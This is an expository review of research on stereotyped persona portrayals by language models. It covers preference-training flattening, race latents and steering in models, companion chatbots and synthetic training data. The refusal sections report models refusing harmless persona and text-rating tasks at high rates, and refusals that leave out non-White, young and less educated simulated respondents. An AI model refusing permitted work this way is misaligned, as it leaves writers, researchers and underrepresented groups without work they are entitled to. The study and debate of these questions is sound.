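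The errors are Wasserstein distances from the real answers, and giving every option an equal share would produce an error of 0.582. After post-training, the largest model estimated a group's opinions far more accurately than it portrayed them. An exaggerated portrayal is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a more accurate understanding of the group, although none of the six groups in this test was defined by race or gender.

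The doubled differences may partly be a side effect of flattening. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the gap between two groups by total variation distance, ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|, where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of the two groups that choose option *i*. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another agree with a statement, the distance is 0.2. A model that always gave each group's majority answer would produce a distance of 1, although it would be right about both majorities. The post-trained models did repeat themselves. Their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar in their word pairs as the base models' answers. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, every model that kept closely to its assigned personas separated the groups by more than six standard deviations, whereas personality researchers would call a gap of two "huge" among people.

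### Four explanations and their predictions

Researchers have offered four explanations for what the portrayals contain. All four may be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Text that names a group often comes from people outside it. | Portrayals resemble what outsiders write, and base models already have the same associations. |
| Training a model to predict likely text favours typical answers. | Base models already lack variety. |
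| Training on people's ratings removes insults and leaves praise. | Hostile content falls after this training, while flattering stereotypes remain. |
| A label in the prompt implies that the group matters to the answer. | Stereotypes weaken when the label seems incidental. |

Wang and colleagues give the first explanation, noting that outsiders often discuss nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, two of the groups whose portrayals leaned towards outsiders' answers. But a model could also learn from group members' own writing to follow a label with talk of identity. Someone who writes "as a Black woman" usually has a reason to mention it, so members' text that names the group tends to be about the group.

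The second explanation fits the evidence poorly, because base models are more varied than instruction-tuned ones. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), base models continued Reddit conversations in more varied ways than their instruction-tuned versions did. In *SimBench* (2025), base models predicted people's answers best on questions where people disagreed widely, while instruction-tuned models did best where people mostly agreed.

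The loss of variety seems to come mainly from preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that followed models through training stage by stage. Fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, then reduced it. A likely reason is typicality bias, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as raters' systematic preference for familiar text over novel text.

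A short calculation shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. Preference training raises the average rating of a model's answers, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose that raters judge all answers equally good except that they reward typical ones, in proportion to the logarithm of the answer's original probability *p*. The best solution is then

*q*(answer) ∝ *p*(answer)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

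where *q* is the new probability, α is the strength of the raters' preference and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model gives 40 percent of its portrayals of a group a theme of overcoming hardship, and 20 percent each to work, family and hobbies, then at γ = 3 the hardship theme rises to 73 percent. No rater has to believe anything about the group for this to happen.

### Insults removed and praise left

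*Marked Personas* (2023) offers a third explanation, that the flattering tone may come from how OpenAI reduced bias in its models. In the rating instructions that OpenAI published for an earlier set of models, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether an answer "denigrates a protected class". A rater who applied it would mark down "lazy" but have no reason to mark down "resilient". The paper could not test this explanation because OpenAI had not published how it reduced bias in the models studied. It also mentions that people's own ethnic stereotypes have become less negative over time, so a model could instead have learned the flattering tone directly from its training text.

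With open models, researchers can compare a model before and after post-training. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Aligned but Blind*. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to a revolver and white to a wallet. In implicit prompts, they had it match the words "black" and "white" with such objects itself. Post-training reduced biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6 to 8.1 percent but raised them from 64.1 to 91.4 percent on the implicit prompts.

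Two details weaken the apparent conclusion that training stops a model from stating a stereotype but leaves the stereotype in place. First, the base model's 49.6 percent is close to what random answers would produce, so it may not have held the opinions that post-training supposedly removed. Second, "black" is also a colour, and the post-trained model's figure hardly changed (93.6 percent) when the implicit prompts specified that meaning. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure fell to 38.5 percent, below chance.

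Sun and colleagues conclude that the post-trained model often does not represent "black" as a possible reference to race, so its safeguards stay inactive. As a test, they replaced the internal activations for "black" and "white" in the smaller Llama 3 8B with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race, and biased matches fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent. A persona prompt explicitly refers to race, so if they are right, the safeguards should be active, which fits the near absence of insults in the portrayals. The experiment did not measure praise, so it does not test the third explanation's prediction that praise should remain.

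### The label as a hint

The fourth explanation is Grice's argument that a speaker who mentions something implies that it matters. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes how a listener who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally infers that there is also a short one. The listener stops making this inference if the speaker keeps adding needless adjectives or using wrong names, because the listener no longer thinks the speaker chose "tall" for a reason.

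Writers mostly mention a person's demographic group when it is relevant. A model trained on their text will therefore tend to make the group more prominent after a label, even if it doesn't reason about anyone's intentions. The weaker stereotypes under interview prompts fit this account, since a person who gives her race in answer to a question isn't choosing to bring it up. A researcher could test the account more directly by telling the model that a computer drew the label at random. If stereotypes appeared at the same rate, relevance would explain little of the stereotyping.

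The strongest objection to drawing conclusions about a model from its portrayals is that they reflect what the prompt asks for. People asked to portray a member of a group also use stereotypes, as the 2022 experiment on portrayed identities found. On this view, a model without any unusual associations would write much the same.

Portrayals of White men dwell much less on identity than portrayals of other groups, even though "White man" is just as explicit a label. This is the usual reply to the claim that the other portrayals focus on identity because the prompt names it. Grice's argument even suggests that Whiteness should get more attention, because writers so rarely name it. The difference must therefore come from what the model associates with each group.

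The reply proves less about the default person. GPT-4's portrayals of White people did mention race, since their distinctive words included "caucasian" and "european" as well as many words for colouring, but they treated it as a matter of looks rather than heritage. The portrayals are not a neutral baseline either, because answers written as a White person clearly leaned towards outsiders' answers in the study by Wang and colleagues. The contrast between the two labels may therefore be between two stereotypes, one less detailed than the other.

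A defender of the models could add that race may matter more to how Asian or Black Americans describe themselves than to how White Americans do. The self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected count against this, but the request for them did not name a race. It would be fairer to ask White and Asian participants to describe themselves as a White or an Asian person, and then compare how often each group writes about heritage.

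### Who appears when the prompt names no group

If White men are a model's default, they should appear when the prompt doesn't specify a person's race or gender. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, using models that are now old. Between August and November 2023, they collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts covered school, work and personal relationships. Half described people as equals, and half gave one character power over another, such as a doctor who provides critical care for a patient.

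Pronouns and titles gave the characters' gender, but race had to come from first names. Shieh and colleagues used records of 27 million voters in Florida, who had stated their own race, and divided each character among races:

share of a race = (voters with that name and race)/(voters with that name)

If 70 percent of the voters with a certain name are White and 30 percent are Black, each character of that name counts as 0.7 of a White character and 0.3 of a Black one. This avoids assigning a common name to a single race, but it cannot show that a particular character named Sarah is Black.

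The stories left out minority groups or put them in subordinate roles. Shieh and colleagues estimated that readers from these groups were hundreds to thousands of times more likely to see their identity portrayed as subordinate than in a representative or empowering way. However, every prompt asked for an "American" character, and that word may have acted as a racial cue. *Marked Personas* cites studies in which models trained on web text equated being American with being White.

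In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the person who had given them. The models had to fill in the person's race, gender, religion and other attributes, and the prompts did not specify a nationality. Five models each did this ten times for each of 826 sets of answers. The table gives the average percentages.

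| Model | White | Women | Men | Nonbinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.0 | 87.8 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.1 | 22.0 | 77.9 | 0.0 |

White was the most common race in every model's portrayals, and less than 1 percent of the people each model invented were Black. Most of the non-white people Claude invented were Asian. Two models invented mostly women, two invented mostly men, and GPT-4o invented a mixture. The questionnaires may have influenced the genders, because GPT-4o had filled them in while simulating a student-aged group that was 79 percent female. But all five models received the same answers, so the differences between them must come from the models.

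A figure near 100 percent shows which race a model gives the highest probability, but not how strong the association is. If a base model gave White a probability of 60 percent and four other races 10 percent each, the sharpening formula with γ = 3 would raise the probability of White to 98 percent. The five models are also at least a generation older than those of late 2026.

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to produce the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The nonbinary share rose to 89 percent in GPT-4o and 97 percent in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to being nonbinary. The scale also asks about breaking with convention, so the models may have responded to that rather than to aggression. Either way, Grice's argument about labels cannot explain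 why the models connected the answers with nonbinary people, because the prompt did not name a group.

The male default persists in other settings. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) examines a model that locates the part of an image a phrase refers to. In the model's training captions, neutral words such as "person" and "someone" referred to a man 63.0 percent of the time, but the model picked a man 84.6 percent of the time. Whether a model takes "person" to mean a man thus depends on the model and the task, and a model can exaggerate the tendency in its training text.

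### Changing a group's representation inside a model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, offers a way to look beyond the wording of the request. A common first step is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads an attribute such as race from the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, not that it affects the output. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes, if at all.

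Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, did this with two Gemma 2 models of 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of thousands of features, called latents, with only a few active at a time. If **h** is the list of activations and **z** the list of latent strengths, then

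**h** ≈ *W***z** + **b**

where each column of *W* is the direction that one latent adds to the activations, and **b** is a constant.

To find a latent for race, the researchers ran hospital discharge summaries of Black and White patients through the two models and recorded each latent's highest value in each summary. They then used regression to find the latents that best predicted the patient's race, which only 4.3 percent of the summaries mentioned. In both models, the best predictor was a latent that responded to references to African Americans. When a Black patient's summary was compared with a White patient's, this latent's value was higher for the Black patient 63 percent of the time in the smaller model and 72 percent in the larger one.

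The latent responded most strongly to words such as "Black" and "African-American". It also responded to some conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But it responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds, incarceration and altercations with the police as well. Part of the model's internal signal for Black people was therefore also a signal for crime and drugs.

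To learn whether this mattered, Ahsan and Wallace raised the latent while the model read a summary of a patient's hospital stay:

*z*′ = *z* + α*z*ₘₐₓ

Here *z* is the latent's strength, *z*ₘₐₓ is the strength of the most active latent, and α sets the size of the change. The model had to state the patient's race and then judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Across 500 summaries, the share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising latents for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

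Ahsan and Wallace chose α on separate summaries, using a formula that rewarded yes answers as well as fluent text, which favours a large effect. The latent also responds to police and gunshot wounds, so raising it may have suggested some violence as well as a race. The experiment shows that race and violence are entangled in the model, but it doesn't show that the model first decides the patient is Black and then infers belligerence.

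Ahsan and Wallace's next test was closer to a persona prompt. They had the models write short case histories of imagined patients with a given condition and counted how many of the patients were Black. They then set the latent to zero and sampled new histories. For comparison, they tried instructing the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes.

| Condition | Original prompt | Instruction added | Latent set to zero |
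|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The latent clearly helped determine whom the models imagined, and removing it weakened the association more than asking the models to be fair did. Much of the association remained, so it also depends on other parts of the model. The method worked less well on more realistic tasks with patients' notes.

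In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) also found race spread over many parts of a model. They searched the last four layers of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for individual neurons that push the output towards words linked with a group. One neuron in Llama favoured "Jamaica", "Caribbean" and "Jazz", and one in Qwen favoured "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation". "Jazz" was also among the words that distinguished imagined Black people in the 2025 self-descriptions. Explicit labels and indirect hints, such as a patient's language, involved partly different neurons, which may help to explain why names and labels produce different portrayals.

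Hu and colleagues then reversed some of these neurons while the models guessed patients' races from indirect hints. Reversing neurons tied to explicit labels removed each model's most common error, such as Llama misidentifying White patients as Asian. Reversing those tied to indirect hints helped less, even where they had been more active. Hu and colleagues argue that bias comes from using knowledge about race where it doesn't belong, not from the knowledge itself. For example, a model needs some association between Black Americans and segregation to answer a history question, but it could leave that association out of a self-description.

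Equal outputs do not prove that a model has no such associations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. The model approved both groups at the same rate, but the average difference between its internal representations of the paired applications grew from layer to layer. Adding that difference back at a sensitive middle layer reversed nearly all decisions, but only in certain directions, and the directions that worked in Gemma were the opposite of those in Qwen2.5.

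The added signal was 5 to 40 times the average difference, which put the model in a state that no ordinary application would cause. The result is therefore better evidence of what someone could make the model do than of what it does by itself. Still, it means that a bland portrayal written under a name prompt does not rule out stereotyped associations.

It is also unclear what a "race direction" inside a model represents. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) derives one from texts in African American and mainstream White English, so it may capture dialect as much as race. The paper's gender direction has stereotypes built in, because it comes from sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect common gender stereotypes. None of these experiments altered a model while it wrote a self-description. A researcher could lower the latent for Black people during a persona prompt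 and check whether "resilience" disappears while the person remains recognizably Black. If "resilience" and the signs that the person is Black always disappeared together, the stereotype would be part of how that model represents the group.

### Whether the effect of a persona carries over

A pattern that belonged to a model's general picture of a group should also survive a change of wording. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this for 57 attributes, including demographics, values and habits. They used seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base and a trained version. The models chose between two answers, A and B, after a short statement about the person. The effect of an attribute is the change in log odds when only that attribute changes:

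effect = ln[*P*(A)/*P*(B)] for one value − ln[*P*(A)/*P*(B)] for the other

If a model chooses A with a probability of 0.8 for a risk-taker and 0.6 for a cautious person, the effect is the difference in log-odds, 1.39 − 0.41, or 0.98. Zhou and colleagues then looked for multipliers, which they call gains, that turn the base model's effects into the trained model's. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

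Training strengthened some effects more than others. Fine-tuning OLMo-3 on example answers increased the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but reduced the effects of gender in all three tasks. Separate multipliers for different effects predicted OLMo-3's answers to new questions slightly better than one shared multiplier, with a typical error of 1.01 rather than 1.05.

Zhou and colleagues applied each model's pattern of gains to every other model, adjusting only its overall strength, and in 40 of 42 cases it predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to the new model. When they reworded the prompt, gains relearned for the new wording did better than gains carried over from the old one in all six models tested. The old gains often did no worse when only the examples in the prompt changed. How one model treats a label therefore poorly predicts how another model will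 treat it, or even how the same model will treat it under a different wording.

In the study's three models with separate training stages, multiplying every log odds by a single number accounted for most of the change during preference training (DPO), but much less of the change during fine-tuning on examples. The typicality formula predicts this pattern, since raising all probabilities to the power γ multiplies every log odds by γ, but other causes could also produce it. If the pattern also holds for free text, preference ratings mostly strengthen or weaken existing associations, and earlier training on the example answers or the original text determines which stereotypes the model keeps.

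In six of eight comparisons with American survey data, the version of a model that responded more strongly to personas matched real answers less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, but it cannot change which of two groups a model portrays as agreeing more with a statement. The models identified the correct group only 57 to 70 percent of the time, whereas two random halves of the real respondents gave the same result 95 percent of the time.

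## Whether models should write such portrayals and how they are used

A model can also refuse to portray a group. In May 2023, ChatGPT was the only model in *Marked Personas* that sometimes did. Its refusals typically began with a statement that it was an AI language model, so Cheng and colleagues counted the answers that contained the phrase "language model". The table gives the results for the six wordings, with an Asian woman as the example.

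| Wording | Answers with "language model" |
|---|---|
| The long instruction for crowdworkers: convince readers that an Asian woman wrote this, without stating it | 0% |
| "Imagine an Asian woman. Please describe her", without saying that she is one | 0% |
| "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Please describe yourself." | 77% |
| "Describe an Asian woman from the first-person perspective." | 67% |
| "Describe an Asian woman." | 100% |
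| "Imagine an Asian woman. Please describe her." | 100% |

The phrase is an imperfect sign, since a model can mention that it is a language model and still describe someone, but the pattern is clear. The second and last wordings make the same request, except that the second forbids naming the group, and that condition alone took the figure from 100 percent to zero.

In one refusal, ChatGPT wrote that it could not describe "a White man or any individual based on their skin color or race" because this promoted stereotyping. The same reason would apply to the two wordings it always accepted, especially the long one. ChatGPT may have learned to refuse requests that look like generalizations about a race, and a writing exercise with a rule attached did not look like one. Its portrayals under those two wordings showed much the same patterns as GPT-4's, so the refusals did little to prevent stereotypes.

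### Refusals in newer models

Several newer open models rarely refuse such requests. When Lutz and colleagues asked models for self-descriptions and short bios in 2025, Llama-3.3-70B and the two OLMo-2 models refused or spoke as an AI in at most 2.4 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B did so more often. Lutz and colleagues suspect that the request to be a person conflicted with a standing instruction to be an assistant. If so, these responses had little to do with concern about stereotypes.

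Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, measured false refusals (refusals of harmless requests) in 16 open models. Each model took on one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a transgender man, and then judged short texts. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama2-7B refused 77 percent of the time, Llama3-8B 23 percent and Llama3.1-8B 6 percent. The refusal rate of Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model fell from 17 percent in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. The rate for Google's Gemma rose from 0.2 percent in Gemma-7B to 13 percent in Gemma2-9B.

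Llama2-13B refused this task about 75 percent of the time even without a persona, so the persona was not always the cause of a refusal. But Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B almost never refused unless the prompt included one.

Racial labels led to the most refusals. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7 percent for a Black persona and 12.3 percent for a White one, compared with 8.3 percent for a Muslim, 4.5 percent for a woman and 4.3 percent for a man. The high rate for White personas suggests that the models reacted to any mention of race, rather than specifically to groups that people often stereotype. These results may not apply to personas describing themselves, because the models were judging texts, and the study covers only small and medium-sized models.

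### The argument over refusal

Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers consider "critical refusal", in which the model declines to portray a demographic group because it recognizes that it cannot do so without relying on stereotypes. Anything the model adds because of a group label must be a generalization about the group, even if it is flattering.

This reasoning is weaker for a single portrayal than for many. A model could describe a Black woman who repairs boilers and collects stamps without implying anything about Black women, much as a novelist invents a character. But hundreds of portrayals form a pattern. The demographic label has no effect if that pattern is the same for every group, and if it differs between groups, the model needs accurate information about how the groups differ.

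Researchers disagree about whether portrayals should differ between groups. Lutz and colleagues argue that models should not make self-descriptions differ on the basis of race or gender alone, because there is little evidence that people's own descriptions can be told apart that way. In *Stereotypically Yours*, a study of companion chatbots with an assigned race, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that uniformity is also a danger, because a chatbot that behaves identically whatever its stated race may default to the dominant group's habits and erase those of other groups. A reasonable compromise would be for portrayals to differ between groups about as much as people's own descriptions do, which researchers can measure.

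Refusing to write such portrayals also has drawbacks. Writers need characters of every background, teachers may want a stereotyped portrayal for a class to critique, and designers have to think about users unlike themselves. When nobody specifies a race, the people a model invents are mostly White, so a model that declined requests to portray minorities would leave readers with mostly White people.

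Refusals can leave people out, as in *Behavioral Coherence* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B answered a questionnaire about stigma three times as each of 627 imagined people, and refused at least once for 107 of them. It did so for 8 percent of those who were White and 75 percent of those whose race was "Other", and for 4 percent of those with some college education and 61 percent of those who had not finished high school.

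These traits overlap, and the model also refused for 60 percent of the 15- to 18-year-olds, so part of the pattern may reflect caution about minors. The model refused all three times for only 17 of the 627, but a researcher who discarded every case with a refusal would lose many of the young, less educated and non-White people whose experiences the questionnaire is supposed to capture.

Raw refusal rates can also exaggerate differences between groups, because some groups appear more often in toxic prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) adjusts for this and finds gaps of at most 1.2 percent in Llama-3-8B and 2.2 percent in Teuken. But even when a prompt was harmless, the name of a group could be enough to trigger a refusal.

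### Portrayals in place of people

Another objection applies when portrayals replace real research participants. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that the harm depends on why the prompt names a group. They object most to questions that only a member can answer, such as what it is like to be a woman in America, because the answer gets its meaning from the speaker's own life. A request for a self-description is a question of this kind.

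They see less harm where identity only influences an answer, as with political opinions, and they accept some use of models to label data that would be too expensive to label by hand. Brainstorming is the easiest use to justify, although it works just as well without demographic labels.

The history of disability research helps explain the concern about models writing such portrayals. Researchers have used blindfolded sighted people in place of blind people, although the two groups interact with the world differently. Relatives and carers who spoke for autistic people often asked for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves wanted accommodations and less stigma.

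A more accurate model would not remove this objection, because the people it portrayed would still have no say. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise argues that a model can organize and compare perspectives, but that the people affected must be able to correct how it portrays them and take part in the institutions that act on its advice. The objection applies much less to fiction, because readers do not take a character's opinions as survey data.

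Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson oppose replacing human participants with a model but accept that one may supplement them, for example in a pilot study, or when a study would otherwise cost too much or expose people to distressing material. Lutz and colleagues also oppose replacing survey respondents, even with better prompts. For other uses, they recommend the interview format and ask researchers to document and justify the role format, the demographic cue and the exact words for each group. This documentation lets other researchers check whether a result depends on one choice of wording, but it doesn't help someone who sees a portrayal in an app, where the full prompt is usually hidden.

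### Companions with an assigned race

In September 2023 Meta introduced AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook. One of them was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who talked about celebrating Juneteenth and Kwanzaa and about her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. The profiles went viral in 2025, when a critic called Liv a caricature of Black culture, and Meta shut them down.

One company invented Liv, but users of companion apps such as Replika can create their own characters. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested how stating a race affects such a character. They combined five races, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands to get 300 imagined people. GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B answered two psychological questionnaires three times as each person. Possible scores range from 29 to 145 for aggression and from 16 to 80 for submissiveness. All three models produced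 usable answers for every imagined person.

The researchers then fitted a regression for each model and questionnaire:

score = *b*₀ + *b*(race) + *b*(gender) + *b*(race and gender together) + *b*(income) + *b*(age)

Because the formula has a separate term for race and gender together, *b*(race) compares only men. The table shows how many points each group of men scored above or below White men of the same age and income. Parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant.

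| Imagined men | Aggression: GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B | Submissiveness: GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | −10.3 | +9.2 | (+1.5) | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Black | (+1.1) | +21.3 | +7.7 | (−0.8) | +3.4 | (−0.2) |
| Hispanic | (−0.2) | +24.6 | +9.5 | (+0.8) | +7.9 | +3.5 |
| Indigenous | (+3.0) | +32.5 | +10.3 | (+0.2) | +7.2 | +3.3 |

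All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive than White men, which matches an old stereotype. The regressions imply that Asian women also score higher on submissiveness than White women, by roughly 4 to 10 points.

GPT-5-nano shows almost no racial differences in aggression among the men it portrays, except that Asian men are less aggressive. Among women, adding the race-and-gender terms gives estimated scores about 6 points higher for Black women than for White women, about 5 points higher for Hispanic women and about 10 points higher for Indigenous women. These gaps are uncertain because the race-and-gender terms were jointly just short of statistical significance.

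The large differences in Ministral-14B come mostly from its White characters, whose aggression scores averaged 76 across gender, income and age, compared with 94 and 97 in the other two models. For Black, Hispanic and Indigenous characters, the three models' scores were within about 6 points of one another. A low income raised both aggression and submissiveness scores in every model. In GPT-5-nano, low-income characters scored 13 points higher on aggression than middle-income ones, so this model still stereotyped by class even though its racial stereotypes were restrained.

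A character that endorses "I agree that I am wrong, even though I know I'm not" on the test may not give way in a conversation. The study also has no answers from real people with the same attributes, so it shows that the models treat groups differently but not how accurate each portrayal is.

### What users wanted from these characters

Wang, Shi and colleagues also interviewed 12 people in the United States who used chatbots as companions. Each chose a name, race and gender for a character and talked to two versions of it, without knowing how they differed. One version was told to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally. The other was told that it had no specified race and should not imply one.

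Only one participant preferred the version that portrayed the chosen race. Some even felt that the version without a race portrayed it better, probably because they had just picked the race themselves and read it into neutral answers. One participant found lines in the race-portraying version, such as "Growing up as an Asian woman, I've learned to balance gratitude with boundaries", "forced", though another found the same version accurate.

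Participants mostly gave the character their own background because they hoped it would understand them. One Asian man said he would want an Asian father figure to comfort him after a bad day. Others were interested in the perspective of a different group. Participants disagreed about how the character's race should show. One thought a few foods or sports would be enough, another wanted a balance between overt references and no sign of culture, and a third wanted no stereotypes.

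The participant who wanted stereotypes kept out of AI contradicted himself when he complained that a Black character did not defend itself, because he expected a Black person to do so. Another participant suggested that a companion should first ask users about their preferences and principles. Their answers would give the model more than a demographic label to work with, but would serve the user's wishes rather than those of the group portrayed. The reaction to Liv showed that a character can also offend people who never asked for it.

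Twelve people cannot represent all users, and the interviews probably overstate how often race comes up in ordinary use. Race hardly mattered in early trials with everyday role-play, like meeting at a party, so the researchers suggested opening questions based on the questionnaires, such as whether the character would use violence to protect its rights.

A companion may also be a poor source of outside perspectives because models tend to adapt to the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) added short biographies of the user to political questions. The answers of every model with enough data moved left when the biography called the user liberal and right when it called the user conservative. A character chosen for its different background could end up repeating the user's politics. Wang, Shi and colleagues recommend that apps tell users that a character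 does not represent a community and that its childhood memories are fiction.

### Design, fiction and training data

In product design, portrayals can influence decisions about people who never see them. Companies such as Synthetic Users sell simulated participants for user research. A stereotyped profile does the most harm when it describes a group the design team never meets, because nobody on the team will notice the mistake. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson note a growing recommendation to base personas on behaviour instead of sensitive demographic attributes. For example, knowing that someone pays bills one-handed on a crowded train is more useful for designing a banking app than knowing her race.

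Fiction gives the user more control. One of the interviewed companion users, a Hispanic woman, drew on her Replika characters for her creative writing. Writers can discard clichés they recognize, so a stereotyped draft does not have to reach any reader. But a writer who sees only one story about a Black woman overcoming prejudice cannot tell that the model gives many other writers the same plot.

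Developers also use invented people to add variety to the synthetic text on which they train models. PersonaHub, released in 2024, is a collection of a billion such personas. A larger collection does not necessarily bring much more variety, however. For *The Chameleon's Limit*, researchers gave eight models 1,144 profiles with 26 attributes each and had them answer a 44-item personality questionnaire. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people by a measure called coverage:

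coverage = (real people with at least one imagined person nearby)/(all real people)

An imagined person counts as nearby if their answers are no further from the real person's than those of the real person's *k*-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage was 0.80 for the best model and 0.06 for the worst. Increasing the number of profiles from 50 to 1,100 helped only a little. Although 1,100 is far short of a billion, this result suggests that adding profiles will not be enough to fill the gaps in coverage.

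Training on character writing lowered coverage. It fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for a version trained further on literary characters. Coverage was 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, 0.56 for a version with similar extra training, and 0.38 for HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning. Results for self-introductions were more mixed, and by one measure the literary version of Llama wrote more varied ones than the original.

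Synthetic portrayals can also pass a stereotype from one model to another. If a theme appears in a share *r* of the ordinary texts about a group and a share *s* of the synthetic ones, and synthetic texts make up a fraction *w* of the total, then the theme's overall share is

(1 − *w*)*r* + *ws*

Suppose that 30 percent of ordinary texts about Black women mention resilience, that 70 percent of synthetic portrayals do, and that a quarter of the texts used to train a new model are synthetic. Then 40 percent of the texts the model learns from mention resilience. A developer could catch this increase by comparing the synthetic portrayals with people's own texts before training.
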